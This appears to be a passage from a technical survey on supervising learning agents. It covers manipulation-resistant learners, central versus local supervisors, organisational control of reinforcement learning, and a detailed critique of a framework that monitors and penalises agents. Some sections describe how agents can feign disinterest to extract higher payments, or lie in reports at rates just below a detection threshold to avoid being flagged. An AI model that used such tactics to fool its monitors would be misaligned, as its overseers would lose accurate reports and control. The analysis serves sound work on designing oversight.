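Game theorists study this problem as a contest between a learner and an optimiser who knows how the learner behaves. Here the supervisor is the learner and the agent is the optimiser. The usual benchmark is the optimiser's Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by openly committing to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, and letting the learner choose its best reply.

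Some common learning algorithms allow an optimiser to earn more than its Stackelberg value. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a small game in which an optimiser with a Stackelberg value of 1/3 earns about 1/2 per round against a learner that follows its payoff gradient. Any learner that does not randomise can be exploited in some game. For example, if a supervisor uses a fixed rule to choose which of two sites to inspect each day, an agent that knows the rule can always cheat at the other site.

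A learner without a budget limit can protect itself by keeping its swap regret low, which means it could not have gained much by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used that action. With a limited budget, no learner can keep its regret low against every opponent, because it must decide whether to spend now or save without knowing what the opponent will do later.

In November 2026, Fikioris and colleagues presented an algorithm that still resists manipulation. The learner forecasts how the opponent's behaviour will affect its payoffs and costs, then chooses its best reply within an even share of the budget. It corrects its forecasts separately for each kind of reply, so an opponent cannot profit by misleading it in one situation and offsetting the error in another.

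Over $T$ rounds, any optimiser earns at most its Stackelberg value, adjusted for the budgets, plus a total of order $\sqrt{T}$. If the optimiser plays a fixed random strategy for long stretches, the learner's average regret over each stretch also tends to zero.

This guarantee would be of limited use to a supervisor. It covers one optimiser, but a supervisor may face several agents that coordinate. It also requires the learner to see, after each round, what each of its actions would have earned and cost, but a supervisor that offers 0.5 does not see what the agent would have done for 0.3. The theorem limits the optimiser's gains but not the supervisor's losses, so an agent willing to forgo income could still do damage.

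The guarantee also allows the pretence in the effort example. The theorem covers games in which both sides move at once. To apply it when the supervisor announces payments first, one would have to treat each rule for responding to payments as one of the agent's actions. One such rule is to act as if uninterested in the work, and the supervisor's best reply to it is to pay 0.5. The agent's Stackelberg value is therefore at least the 0.325 it earns by pretending, so a supervisor could be non-manipulable in this sense and still pay 0.5 forever.

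Simple rules can be enough in special cases. The companion paper *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) studies repeated auctions in which a bidder bids a multiple of each item's value, raising the multiple after underspending and lowering it after overspending. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, a rival can gain at most order $T^{2/3}$ above the benchmark. The proof requires that the bidder never values an item at a tiny but positive fraction of what the rival does. Without that condition, the rival can exploit the bidder's slow adjustment and gain almost in proportion to $T$.

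A supervisor with many agents can also make pretence unprofitable by paying them all the same rate. If 100 agents each value their effort at 0.4 and the supervisor bases a common payment on their average behaviour, one agent that hides its interest raises the payment only from 0.300 to 0.302. The agent gains about 0.001 per round from the higher payment but loses 0.08 by holding back effort. However, a common rate gives up the benefit of targeting, which raised the net result from 0.625 to 0.667 in the earlier example with two agents. The protection also disappears if the agents hide their interest together.

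## One central supervisor or many local ones

In most of the systems so far, one supervisor monitors all the agents and makes every decision. In a large system this can be too much work for one program, and if the agents have different owners, the owners may not be willing to send their data to one place. Several supervisors can instead divide the work, each monitoring only part of the system.

### What each arrangement sees, sends and survives

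| Arrangement | What a supervisor sees | What it must communicate | What happens when one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single supervisor | The whole system | Reports from every agent to one place, and orders back | Supervision stops |
| Replicas of one supervisor | The whole system, in every copy | The same reports to every copy, plus messages that keep the copies in agreement | The other copies carry on, unless they share the fault |
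| Hierarchy | Its own group in detail, or summaries of all groups at the top | Reports within groups, summaries upwards, orders downwards | One group loses supervision, or all groups lose coordination if the top fails |
| Network of peers | Its own group, plus what neighbours pass on | Reports within groups, summaries between neighbours | One group loses supervision, and the others stop hearing about it |

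Alqithami's system replicates its governor, which protects against crashes. If three copies act by majority, two can keep working after one crashes. But if the program is faulty, all three make the same mistake. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) raises a similar concern about supervisors built on the same kind of language model as the agents they watch, since they can share the agents' biases and fail together.

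The number of messages grows with the number of agents, at a rate that depends on how they are organised. According to *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026), delegation through a tree of managers takes on the order of $n \log n$ messages for $n$ agents, while negotiation between pairs can take $n^2$. For 1,000 agents, that is roughly 10,000 messages compared with a million. Peers that talk only to their neighbours send far fewer messages, but information spreads slowly. In a row of 100 supervisors, information needs 99 exchanges to get from one end to the other.

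Seeing more of the system doesn't always help a supervisor. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) describes a simulated neighbourhood where agents manage wind turbines, solar panels and batteries, and an attacker falsifies the power values in one agent's messages. Observers that saw only the timing and volume of messages could not reliably detect the attack, even with data from the whole network. When observers could read the messages, those that each watched a single agent did best.

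A central controller can respond to the attack more easily because it can exclude the compromised agent and reassign its solar panels. A local controller can warn the neighbours, but it may lack the information to identify an agent that could take over the panels. Frost and Nieße therefore propose two levels, with local observers that read messages and a central observer that monitors only overall traffic.

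### When local supervisors have local goals

Dividing the work may also divide the goal. Suppose the 4,000 drivers on the Braess network live in $k$ equally large districts, and each district has an authority that assigns its own drivers to routes so as to minimise their total travel time. If an authority has $N$ drivers and $x$ of them use the shortcut, moving one more there delays its own drivers by a total of $(N+x)/200$ minutes. It ignores the delay to drivers from other districts. At equilibrium, the number of drivers on the shortcut is

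$$\frac{9000\,k}{k+1} - 4000,$$

up to the maximum of 4,000.

| Authorities | Drivers on the shortcut | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 64.69 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 67.5 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 73.8 |
| 8 or more | 4,000 | 80 |

With two authorities, trips are already longer than they would be with the shortcut closed. Eight authorities achieve nothing, although each has complete control over its 500 drivers. Local supervisors need a common goal or a way to settle conflicts between their goals.

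### Organisational control of learning

In 2009, Chongjie Zhang, Sherief Abdallah and Victor Lesser proposed a network of local supervisors for agents that do have a common goal. Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah (2010), in *Self-Organization for Coordinating Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, extended the scheme and tested it on a grid of agents that process tasks. An agent receives tasks from outside or from its neighbours, and either adds each one to its own queue or forwards it to a neighbour. The aim is a short average service time, which includes forwarding, waiting and processing. Supervision runs in cycles:

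1. For 500 time steps, the agents work and learn without contacting their supervisors.
2. Each agent reports its average workload and average reward to its supervisor.
3. Each supervisor works out the average workload of its group and exchanges this figure with the supervisors of adjacent groups.
4. It sends its agents rules and suggestions, which apply until the next ones arrive.

A rule forbids certain actions in certain states. In the experiments, an agent whose workload was above its group's average could not add a task to its own queue. A suggestion has a degree $d$ between −1 and 1, and it might encourage an agent to forward tasks towards a less busy group. If the agent has learned to take an action with probability $\pi$, it now takes it with probability

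$$\pi_A = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a rule forbids the action,}\\ \pi + \pi\,\eta\,d & \text{if } d \le 0,\\ \pi + (1-\pi)\,\eta\,d & \text{if } d > 0. \end{cases}$$

The factor $\eta = 1000/(1000 + v)$ shrinks as the number of times the agent has visited the state, $v$, grows, so suggestions matter most while the agent has little experience of its own. Suppose an agent forwards tasks to a particular neighbour 30% of the time and receives a suggestion of 0.5 to do so. The formula raises this to 65% at first but only to 47.5% after 1,000 visits, before any rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1.

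Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah ran the system ten times with 324 agents. In one version tasks arrived at the middle of each side of the grid, and in the other they arrived in one corner:

| Supervision | Service time, sides | Time steps to settle, sides | Service time, corner | Time steps to settle, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 13,000 | Did not settle | – |
| 36 groups of 9 | 29.1 | 10,000 | Did not settle | – |
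| 9 groups of 36 | 29.3 | 8,500 | 44.9 | 12,500 |
| Groups that adapt | 29.0 | 6,500 | 42.9 | 10,500 |

When tasks arrived at the sides, the three kinds of supervision gave almost the same service time, and the choice of groups mainly affected how fast the agents settled. When tasks arrived in the corner, the choice of groups determined whether the agents settled at all. Some supervisors of small, overloaded groups classified them as lightly loaded because neighbouring groups had even more work, and so gave their agents the wrong suggestions. Supervisors of large groups had information about more agents, but their averages hid differences within each group.

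In the adaptive version, supervisors traded agents. They estimated how strongly each pair of agents interacted from how often one affected the other and how good or bad the results were. Each supervisor offered agents on the edge of its group to neighbouring supervisors, who bid for those that interacted more strongly with their own groups. If an agent's interaction strengths add up to 2 with its current group and 5 with the neighbouring one, moving it raises the total strength within groups by 3. Every trade raises this total, so trading eventually stops, although a larger reshuffle might still raise it further. With tasks arriving at the sides, these groups used 6.6 messages per task, compared with 5.8 without supervision.

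*Combining Dynamic Reward Shaping and Action Shaping for Coordinating Multi-Agent Learning* (Zhu, Zhang and Lesser, 2013) turned the same rules and suggestions into bonuses and penalties. Its experiments used 729 agents in 81 groups of nine. When tasks arrived along the boundary, agents without supervision took 20,500 steps to settle. Rules and suggestions alone cut this to 15,000, bonuses and penalties alone to 12,500, and both together to 8,500. Rules and suggestions take effect immediately, but only in the states they name. A penalty takes longer to learn from, but it also lowers the agent's estimates for states that lead to the penalised one.

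This experiment used a different learning algorithm. Groups of nine also settled when tasks arrived in a corner, as did unsupervised agents, so the earlier failure of small groups is not a general result.

Supervisors can also help agents learn from one another. In *Context-Based Concurrent Experience Sharing in Multiagent Systems*, Garant, da Silva and colleagues (2017) had supervisors look for agents in similar situations and pass each one's experience to the others. Adding supervisors gives each one less to compute, but also a smaller group in which it is less likely to find agents that match. Sharing experience improved performance in a network of hundreds of agents.

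In all three studies, the agents followed whatever their supervisors sent and worked towards a common goal. None tested whether agents with conflicting interests would report their workloads truthfully.

### The price of governance

Yu (2018), in *The Price of Governance*, proposed a way of choosing the size of the groups. It compares the loss from decentralisation with the cost of centralisation:

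$$L = \frac{\psi_{\text{opt}} - \psi_{\text{dis}}}{\psi_{\text{opt}}}, \qquad C = \frac{\varphi_{\text{dis}}}{\varphi_{\text{opt}}}.$$

Here $\psi_{\text{opt}}$ and $\varphi_{\text{opt}}$ are the performance and communication cost under one central supervisor, and $\psi_{\text{dis}}$ and $\varphi_{\text{dis}}$ are the same quantities for the arrangement being tested. Yu calls $L$ the price of anarchy, but it is a share between 0 and 1 rather than the usual ratio of costs. If a central supervisor gets 100 agents to agree and local groups get 80 at a quarter of the communication cost, then $L = 0.2$ and $C = 0.25$.

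A combining function turns the two numbers into one, called the price of governance, and the best group size minimizes it. Yu uses $\sqrt{L^2 + C^2}$, which is 0.32 in this example.

**Agreeing on a norm.** In the first case study, agents on a grid play a game with their neighbours in which they gain by choosing the same action and lose by choosing different ones. Left to themselves, they often form regions with different habits. Yu's supervision has five steps:

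1. Divide the grid into square groups, each with a governor at its centre.
2. Each agent reports its action and reward. The governor takes the most common action as the group's opinion and records its average reward, $u$.
3. The governor compares notes with a neighbouring governor and adopts the neighbour's opinion with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(u_{\text{neighbour}} - u_{\text{own}})})$. The result is its supervision policy.
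4. An agent whose action matches this policy lowers its learning rate, and one whose action differs raises it. With the learning rate and the adjustment parameter both at 0.1, the new rate is 0.09 after a match and 0.19 after a mismatch.
5. Calculate $L$ and $C$ for different group sizes and choose the size with the lowest price of governance.

The fourth step pushes agents towards the governor's choice only indirectly. A higher learning rate makes recent experience count for more, which favours the policy if the agent's neighbours already follow it. The third step also has less effect than it seems to. Yu sets $\beta$ to 0.1, so if the reward is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the probability of copying a neighbour stays between 0.45 and 0.55 however well the neighbour's group is doing.

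On a grid of 100 agents, averaged over 1,000 runs, supervised agents reached more agreement than unsupervised ones. Adjusting how often agents explored, alone or together with the learning rate, worked especially well. Yu then tried different group sizes on a grid of 900 agents, measured the loss by the share of agents outside the norm, and fitted the curve

$$L = \frac{0.0174}{C + 0.0299} + 0.0821.$$

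On this curve, the loss is 0.66 with no central communication, 0.22 with a tenth of the full amount and 0.10 with the full amount, so most of the benefit comes from a small amount of centralisation. Yu reports that groups of 7 by 7 agents have the lowest price of governance.

This answer depends on the combining function, which Yu chose as an illustration. Other functions give different best points on the same curve:

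| Combining function | Cost of centralisation at the best point | Loss from decentralisation at the best point |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{L^2 + C^2}$ | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| $L + C$ | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| $4L + C$ | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| $L + 4C$ | 0.04 | 0.35 |

A system where disagreement is dangerous should therefore have larger groups than one where communication overhead is high. The best group size also depends on how that overhead is measured. Yu uses the distance between agents and their governor, reasoning that the number of messages would hardly differ. For programs running in the same data centre, distance may add almost no overhead.

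In the second case study, 900 people decide each night whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if at most 540 come. Each governor learns which of 50 attendance probabilities to ask of its group, or copies one from another governor. Members then move their own probabilities a tenth of the way towards it. If a member attends with probability 0.6 and the governor asks for 0.5, the member's new probability is 0.59.

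Without governors, attendance kept fluctuating around the limit. One governor for each 10-by-10 group made overcrowded nights far less common, and a single governor for all 900 people did better still. A single governor has to aim slightly below the limit because attendance varies by chance. If everyone attends with probability 0.6, the bar is overcrowded on nearly half of all nights, but at 0.56 it is overcrowded on fewer than one night in a hundred. Nine governors also have a conflict of interest, like the traffic authorities, because each group gains by sending more people while the others hold back.

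For this case, Yu scales loss so that the group size with the highest average reward gets 0 and the one with the lowest gets 1, and scales cost the same way. A tiny difference in reward between group sizes would therefore count as much as a large one. Yu also found that larger populations had a lower optimal price of governance, but because of this scaling, the result does not show how much more reward their members earned.

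### Supervisors that only pass on information

*Distributed Team Orchestration via Supervisor Networks* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) studies supervisors that inform agents rather than pay, punish or restrict them. Several teams compete over many rounds, and each agent sees only what its own teammates do. Supervisors tell each agent how often the other teams have chosen each combination of actions.

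Agents maximise their own payoffs, but the game is such that when one agent changes its action, its payoff and its team's score change by the same amount. The teams' scores always add up to zero. In each round:

1. One agent in each team reconsiders its action while its teammates repeat theirs. It uses a supervisor's estimates to calculate the expected payoff $u(a)$ of each action $a$, then chooses with probability proportional to $e^{u(a)/\tau}$. A smaller $\tau$ makes it more likely to choose the best action.
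2. Each team reports what its members did to its own supervisor or supervisors.
3. A supervisor updates its running average for each team that reports to it. For every other team, it takes the average of its neighbours' estimates.

The first theorem states that every supervisor's estimates approach those of a supervisor that sees every team. The theorem assumes that each team reports to at least one supervisor and that the links between supervisors connect the whole network within every window of $B$ rounds. With ordinary running averages, the error after $k$ rounds is of order $1/k$.

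The bound also has a term that depends on the network and shrinks more slowly with more supervisors. In the worst case, this term halves about every 450 rounds with three supervisors connected in every round, but only about every 130,000 rounds with five. In simulations, five supervisors also converged more slowly than three, and less frequent communication slowed both networks.

The second theorem bounds how far play is from equilibrium, measured by adding up what each team could gain by changing its strategy alone. In the long run this gap is at most $\tau \ln |\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible combinations of all agents' actions. For five teams of two agents with two actions each, there are 1,024 combinations, so with $\tau = 0.1$ the bound is 0.69. The same bound holds for agents that observe every team directly, so relaying information through supervisors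 delays the result but doesn't weaken the final guarantee. The supervisors help each team play well against the others, but they cannot raise the teams' combined score because the scores add up to zero.

To test resilience, Zhu, Chen and colleagues let two of five teams lie about their actions in half of the rounds. Supervisors checked half of the reports, and each check was wrong 5% of the time. On average, an honest team fails a check in 2.5% of rounds and a lying team in 25%. After the first 50 rounds, a supervisor flagged any team that had failed in more than 10% of rounds. It permanently stopped sending that team estimates and using its reports.

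The honest teams' gap fell to a small value. A method without checks kept a large gap, but that figure included the lying teams, so the comparison is uneven. With these settings, the theorem's bound on the probability of a wrong decision is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Waiting about 105 rounds before flagging anyone would bring the bound below 5%. A team that lied in fewer than one round in six could also avoid the flag, because its expected failure rate would stay below the threshold.

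The supervisors themselves never lied or crashed. Each team in this setup had only one supervisor, so if a supervisor had crashed, its teams would have stopped receiving new estimates and the rest of the network would have had only old information about them.

### Conflicting orders

When groups overlap, an agent may receive conflicting orders, even from a single supervisor. In the task system of Zhu, Zhang and Lesser, an agent near two other groups may get two suggestions about the same action. If both have the same sign, it uses the larger number, and otherwise it adds them. Suggestions of 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.5, while 0.5 and −0.3 become 0.2. The rule is odd for two negative suggestions because it discards the stronger warning, turning −0.8 and −0.2 into −0.2.

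For bans, supervisory control theory has fusion rules, which combine several supervisors' decisions about the same event. *Do What You Know* (2021) credits Yoo and Lafortune with recognising in 2002 that a designer can choose a separate rule for each event. For example, opening a gate might require permission from every supervisor, while any one of them could sound an alarm.

Supervisors can also block each other without disagreeing about any single event. Suppose one opens the entrance to the Braess shortcut only after the exit has opened, and another opens the exit only after the entrance has opened. Each rule works by itself, but together they keep both gates shut. *Markov Clustering based Fully Automated Nonblocking Hierarchical Supervisory Control* (2025) deals with such cases by adding higher-level supervisors, called coordinators.

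Finding these conflicts can be hard. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) notes that deciding whether an arbitrary number of components can block one another is PSPACE-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. But it also cites evidence that computers can directly check systems with more than 100 million states.

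Local supervisors that depend on a coordinator can no longer work independently. *On Coparanormality in Distributed Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2017) describes an alternative in which the designer first computes one global supervisor and then splits it into local controllers that are guaranteed not to conflict. The designer must be able to model the whole system in advance, which may be impossible if its parts have different owners.

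An agent paid by several supervisors responds to the total payment, as *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) also assumes. The payments do not block one another, but they can cancel out. Economists call this situation common agency. *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication* (2017) traces its study to the 1980s, including work on regulators with conflicting aims.

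The agent from the previous section, whose effort equals its payment per unit, now has two supervisors. One gains 1 from each unit of effort and the other loses 0.5. If each sets its incentive as the best reply to the other's, the first pays 0.83 per unit and the second charges 0.67. The agent receives a net 0.17 per unit, so its effort is also 0.17. If the supervisors had maximised their combined result, they would have paid a total of 0.25 per unit.

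Supervisors that want the same thing also do worse when they act separately. If two supervisors each gain 1 from each unit of the agent's effort, each pays 0.33 per unit and the agent's effort is 0.67. Acting together, they would pay a combined 1 per unit and get an effort of 1. Separately, each offers too little because it ignores the other's gain from the extra effort.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes two types of equilibrium among several principals who pay one agent. In a cooperative equilibrium the agent makes no profit, while in a competitive one it keeps some. A learning agent makes the supervisors' task harder, because if two of them change their payments at the same time, neither can tell how much of the change in the agent's behaviour was due to its own payment.

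## A complete supervisor tested in simulation

Most experiments so far test one part of a supervisor's job, such as setting a toll or choosing which actions to ban. Alqithami combines the parts in the Adaptive Accountability Framework, which records what agents do, detects when their behaviour drifts, estimates which agents are responsible, and penalises or overrides them. Alqithami also offers a theorem that penalties that take few resources to apply keep violations rare, and a large simulation that tests penalties separately from the other interventions.

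In the simulation, agents share a pool of 100 units of a resource such as bandwidth or electricity. Each agent requests an amount at every step. In the standard setting, if the requests add up to more than 100, the agents receive shares in proportion to their requests. The norm forbids requests of 60 or more, and an agent that breaks it loses 0.2 units of reward, with or without a supervisor. This penalty is small compared with what an agent can gain by asking for more. If nine agents ask for 50 and the tenth asks for 70, the tenth receives 13.5 units instead of the 10 it would get by asking for 50.

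### The supervisor's objective

The supervisor chooses interventions $\sigma_t$ to solve

$$\min_{\{\sigma_t\}}\ \limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{C_T}{T}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta J_{\text{soc}}\le\delta_{\text{perf}},\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{Cost}(\sigma_t)]\le c_{\max}.$$

$C_T$ is the number of violations in the first $T$ steps. $\Delta J_{\text{soc}}$ is the shortfall in average social reward compared with a hypothetical system in which everyone obeys the norms. $\delta_{\text{perf}}$ caps this shortfall, and $c_{\max}$ caps the expected intervention cost. Shutting down most of the agents would reduce violations but exceed the first cap, and having people check every message would exceed the second.

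### Recording events

At every step, each agent produces a 40-byte record. It contains the time, the agent's identity, its reward, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of what it observed and did. An auditor can check the original data against its hash, but cannot recover the data from the hash alone. Servers chain the records together so that nobody can alter an old one unnoticed.

Alqithami puts the storage for 100 agents and a million steps at 492 megabytes, but his formula gives about 6.6 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can still hold.

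The servers then look for links between events with Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another. Similar actions have unrelated hashes, so only the rewards in the record are much use for this. Prediction also doesn't prove causation. If two agents react to the same shortage, the faster agent's behaviour will predict the slower one's without causing it. Alqithami's proof that false links stay rare treats the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ as equal to 1, although it is infinite, so the stated bound does not follow.

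### Detecting drift

For each norm, the supervisor tracks a number $Z_t$, such as the inequality of rewards or the length of a queue. It feeds this number into a cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations until they amount to convincing evidence:

$$S \leftarrow \max\{0,\ S + Z_t - \mu_0 - \delta\}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the normal value and $\delta$ is a margin for harmless fluctuations. When $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$, the supervisor raises an alarm and resets $S$ to zero.

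Suppose inequality is normally 0.10, the margin is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.45. If inequality rises to 0.22 and stays there, $S$ grows by 0.10 per step and the alarm triggers on the fifth step. A single spike to 0.40 adds only 0.28, which drains away over the next 14 steps.

The threshold also adapts. With a target alarm rate of $\alpha = 0.05$, each alarm raises it by 0.95 times a gradually shrinking step size, and each quiet step lowers it by 0.05 times that step size. The two balance when one step in 20 brings an alarm. The rule counts every alarm because the detector can't distinguish false alarms from real ones, although Alqithami describes it as controlling false alarms. If nothing is wrong, the threshold keeps falling until chance fluctuations set off an alarm in one step out of 20. Each alarm leads to 25 steps of penalties, so at least one agent would be under penalty most of the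 time even in a healthy system. A lower limit on the threshold would prevent this.

### Scoring responsibility

To assign blame for an event $e$, the supervisor follows the recorded links backwards. A path with $m$ links from an agent's action to the event has a weight of $0.8^m$, so short paths count for more than long ones. If $w_i$ is the total weight of agent $i$'s paths and there are $N$ agents, the agent's responsibility is

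$$\rho_i(e) = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_N}.$$ If agent A acts, agent B reacts and B's reaction leads to a violation, then B has a path of length 1 and A a path of length 2. B gets 0.56 of the blame and A gets 0.44, even if B's reaction was routine.

Alqithami's formal model uses a different rule, based on the Shapley value from game theory. For each possible group of agents, the rule considers whether the event would still have happened if only that group had been able to influence it. Each agent's share is the average difference it makes by joining these groups. If the violation needed both A and B, each would get half. This rule matches the ordinary idea of blame better, but it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise.

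Under the path rule, the scores add up to 1 whenever the supervisor finds any path, so agents can receive all the blame for a violation caused mostly by an outside shock. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that blame can always be divided completely when people are involved. It considers loops in which humans and AI agents influence each other, and proves that above a certain level of AI autonomy no scheme can meet completeness and three other requirements at once. That level is $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of members in the smallest loop, so it is lowest, at one half, for one person and one agent.

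### Escalating

After an alarm, the supervisor adds up each agent's responsibility over the last 25 steps to get a total score $\tilde\rho_i$ and selects the agents with the highest scores. It has three kinds of intervention:

1. **Penalty.** Each selected agent loses $\lambda\tilde\rho_i$ of its reward at every step for the next 25 steps.
2. **Policy patch.** An agent that has triggered two penalties within 100 seconds gets a small neural network that blocks actions violating the norm.
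3. **Link throttling.** If the supervisor suspects collusion, it multiplies the weight of the link between agents $i$ and $j$ by $1 - \tilde\rho_i\tilde\rho_j$ for 25 steps.

Three separate alerts within 300 seconds trigger a failsafe, in which the supervisor freezes the agents' learning rates and calls in a human operator.

The throttling rule needs a correction. Total scores can exceed 1 because they cover many events, and the rule would multiply the link weight between two agents with scores of 1.5 by −1.25.

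### The bounded-compromise theorem

Alqithami's main theoretical claim is that penalties alone keep the long-run violation rate at or below

$$\eta^* = \frac{\alpha H}{\lambda H - g_{\max}},$$

where

- $\eta^*$ is the ceiling on the violation rate,
- $\alpha$ is the target rate of false alarms per step,
- $H$ is the number of steps a penalty lasts,
- $\lambda$ is the penalty per step for an agent that bears all the blame, and
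- $g_{\max}$ is the most that misbehaving agents can gain per step.

The theorem requires $\lambda H$ to be greater than $g_{\max}$. It also assumes that the network loses at most 20% of the records, that no agent has too many links, and that the agents' policies change more and more slowly.

A designer who wants a particular ceiling can solve the formula for the penalty:

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\eta^*} + \frac{g_{\max}}{H}.$$

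With $\alpha = 0.05$, $H = 25$, $g_{\max} = 1$ and $\eta^* = 0.1$, this gives 0.54. Alqithami instead gives $\lambda = (g_{\max} + \alpha H)/(H\eta^*)$, which equals 0.9. This is an algebraic slip, but it is harmless if the theorem is correct, because a penalty of 0.9 would lower the ceiling to 0.058.

### Problems with the proof

The theorem is not correct as stated. One sign is that the ceiling depends on the unit of reward. If designers count rewards in tenths of a unit, the penalty becomes 5.4 and the gain becomes 10. This changes nothing for the agents, but it lowers the formula's ceiling from 0.1 to 0.01.

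The error comes from mixing violations with rewards. The proof in the appendix gives an upper bound of $\alpha H - (\lambda H - g_{\max})$ on the expected sum of $Y_t - \eta^*$ over a penalty window, where $Y_t$ is 1 if a violation occurs at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of 0.54, this bound is −11.25, but the sum over 25 steps cannot fall below −2.5, its value when no violations occur.

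The proof also compares a whole window of penalties with a single step of gain. The appendix first puts the gain over the window at $g_{\max}H$ and then subtracts only $g_{\max}$. With the missing factor restored, the formula for the penalty becomes $\alpha/\eta^* + g_{\max}$. The table shows what happens to an agent that bears all the blame and violates the norm throughout a window:

| Formula for the penalty | Penalty per step | Paid over 25 steps | Gained over 25 steps |
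|---|---|---|---|
| Solved from the theorem | 0.54 | 13.5 | 25 |
| Given by Alqithami | 0.90 | 22.5 | 25 |
| With the missing factor restored | 1.50 | 37.5 | 25 |

Under either of the first two formulas, an agent still gains more than it loses by violating the norm. To deter violations, the penalty per step must exceed the gain per step, or the total penalty must exceed the total gain over the same window.

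The role of $\alpha$ in the formula is also wrong, because it implies that fewer alarms mean fewer violations. If $\alpha$ is 0.001 and the penalty is 0.54, the ceiling is 0.002. But the detector's threshold would then rise until only one step in 1,000 brought an alarm, and penalties would cover at most 2.5% of steps. An agent that gained 1 from every violation would lose an average of 0.0135 per step to penalties, so it would have no reason to stop.

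The proof assumes that violations outside the penalty windows average $\eta^* + \alpha$. Nothing in the framework ensures this, and the assumption is close to what the theorem is supposed to prove.

Alqithami also states the condition in another form, that the supervisor's average cost must exceed the adversary's gain. Since he counts computing time as a cost, a supervisor could meet this condition by running slower software. He claims that the bound holds for any number of Byzantine agents, which may behave arbitrarily, as long as the network is well enough connected. But a Byzantine agent may ignore its reward, in which case no penalty will influence it.

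### Shared blame and late penalties

The theorem multiplies each agent's penalty by its share of the blame. If ten agents are equally responsible, a penalty of 0.54 becomes 0.054 for each. If $g_{\max}$ is the whole group's gain and the agents share it in the same proportions as the blame, the comparison between penalty and gain doesn't change. But if each agent gains 1, the supervisor needs a total penalty above 10 to deter ten equally responsible agents.

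On the Braess network, all 4,000 drivers share the blame equally for congestion on the shortcut, so the supervisor would have to set $\lambda$ at 90,000 minutes to give each driver a penalty equal to the 22.5-minute toll. The toll works at 22.5 minutes because it charges each driver for the delay that one more car causes, not for a share of the total.

Sharing blame can also make learning less predictable. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a class of games in which agents that learn separately provably converge to an equilibrium. It includes games where each agent's reward is a common reward plus a term that depends only on the state and its own action. A fine on an agent's own request fits this form, but a fine for its share of the blame generally does not, because the share depends on what the others did. (The resource game is outside this form anyway, since each agent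 keeps its own allocation.)

The timing of the penalty is also a problem. The supervisor fixes the penalty when the alarm goes off and then applies the same amount for 25 steps, even if the agent stops the violation. A simple Q-learner that credits each reward to its latest action would therefore lower its estimate of violating if it continued, but would lower its estimate of obeying by just as much if it stopped.

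An agent that looks further ahead could learn that violations lead to later penalties, if it cares enough about the future. *Accountability in Dynamic Networks* (2016) states this condition for a model in which agents pass on reports of who has defected and neighbours punish the defectors. The method works if the reports can spread without going through the defector and the agents are "sufficiently patient". Alqithami's theorem does not include a condition about patience.

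The penalty needed to deter an agent depends heavily on how much the agent discounts future rewards. For example, an agent might gain 1 per step for nine steps, until the alarm goes off, then stop and receive a penalty of $\lambda$ on each of the next 25 steps. If it values future rewards as much as present ones, any penalty above 0.36 outweighs the gain. If it discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 1.70, and with a factor of 0.5, it has to exceed 511.

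### Why the penalty is not potential-based shaping

Alqithami describes the penalty as potential-based reward shaping, which leaves optimal policies unchanged. He also writes that it makes undesirable equilibria "strictly sub-optimal". The two statements cannot both be true, because Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium of a stochastic game.

The penalty is not potential-based. To make it so, the supervisor would have to subtract reward from an agent when a penalty window opened and return it, adjusted for discounting, when the window closed. The agent would then lose nothing by violating the norm. A penalty that changes which behavior is best for an agent cannot be potential-based, so the supervisor has to check that the penalty doesn't create new problems.

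### What the simulations found

The system may still work in practice even though the proof fails. Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations in 324 regimes, which are combinations of settings such as the number of agents and the size of the built-in fine. That is 270 runs per regime, enough for 30 of each of the nine arrangements he compared. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization.

The full system reduced violations in 96% of regimes compared with unsupervised agents, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. Welfare changed by 0.4%.

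Alqithami also switched off parts of the system to find out which of them mattered. The table gives the violation rate in the standard setting, which has no Byzantine agents:

| Arrangement | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Penalties alone | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.708 |
| Full system without attribution | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Patches alone | 0.411 | 0.627 | 0.630 |
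| Full system | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Fixed clamp on every request | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Penalties had no measurable effect, and patches alone did as well as the full system. This result contradicts Alqithami's conclusion that local penalties in proportion to responsibility are enough. The experiment does not show why the penalties failed. They may have been too small compared with the gain from a greedy request, or too loosely connected to the action that caused them.

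Patches work differently because they prevent an agent from carrying out the forbidden action. The table counts only the requests that agents carried out, so a patch lowers the rate even if the agent has learned nothing and would return to greedy requests without the patch.

Removing attribution eliminated the whole benefit. This suggests that the supervisor needs some way to decide whom to patch, but not necessarily this one. Alqithami did not compare the ledger and its causal paths with a simpler rule, such as patching whoever asked for the most. In the resource game, that rule would find the violators directly.

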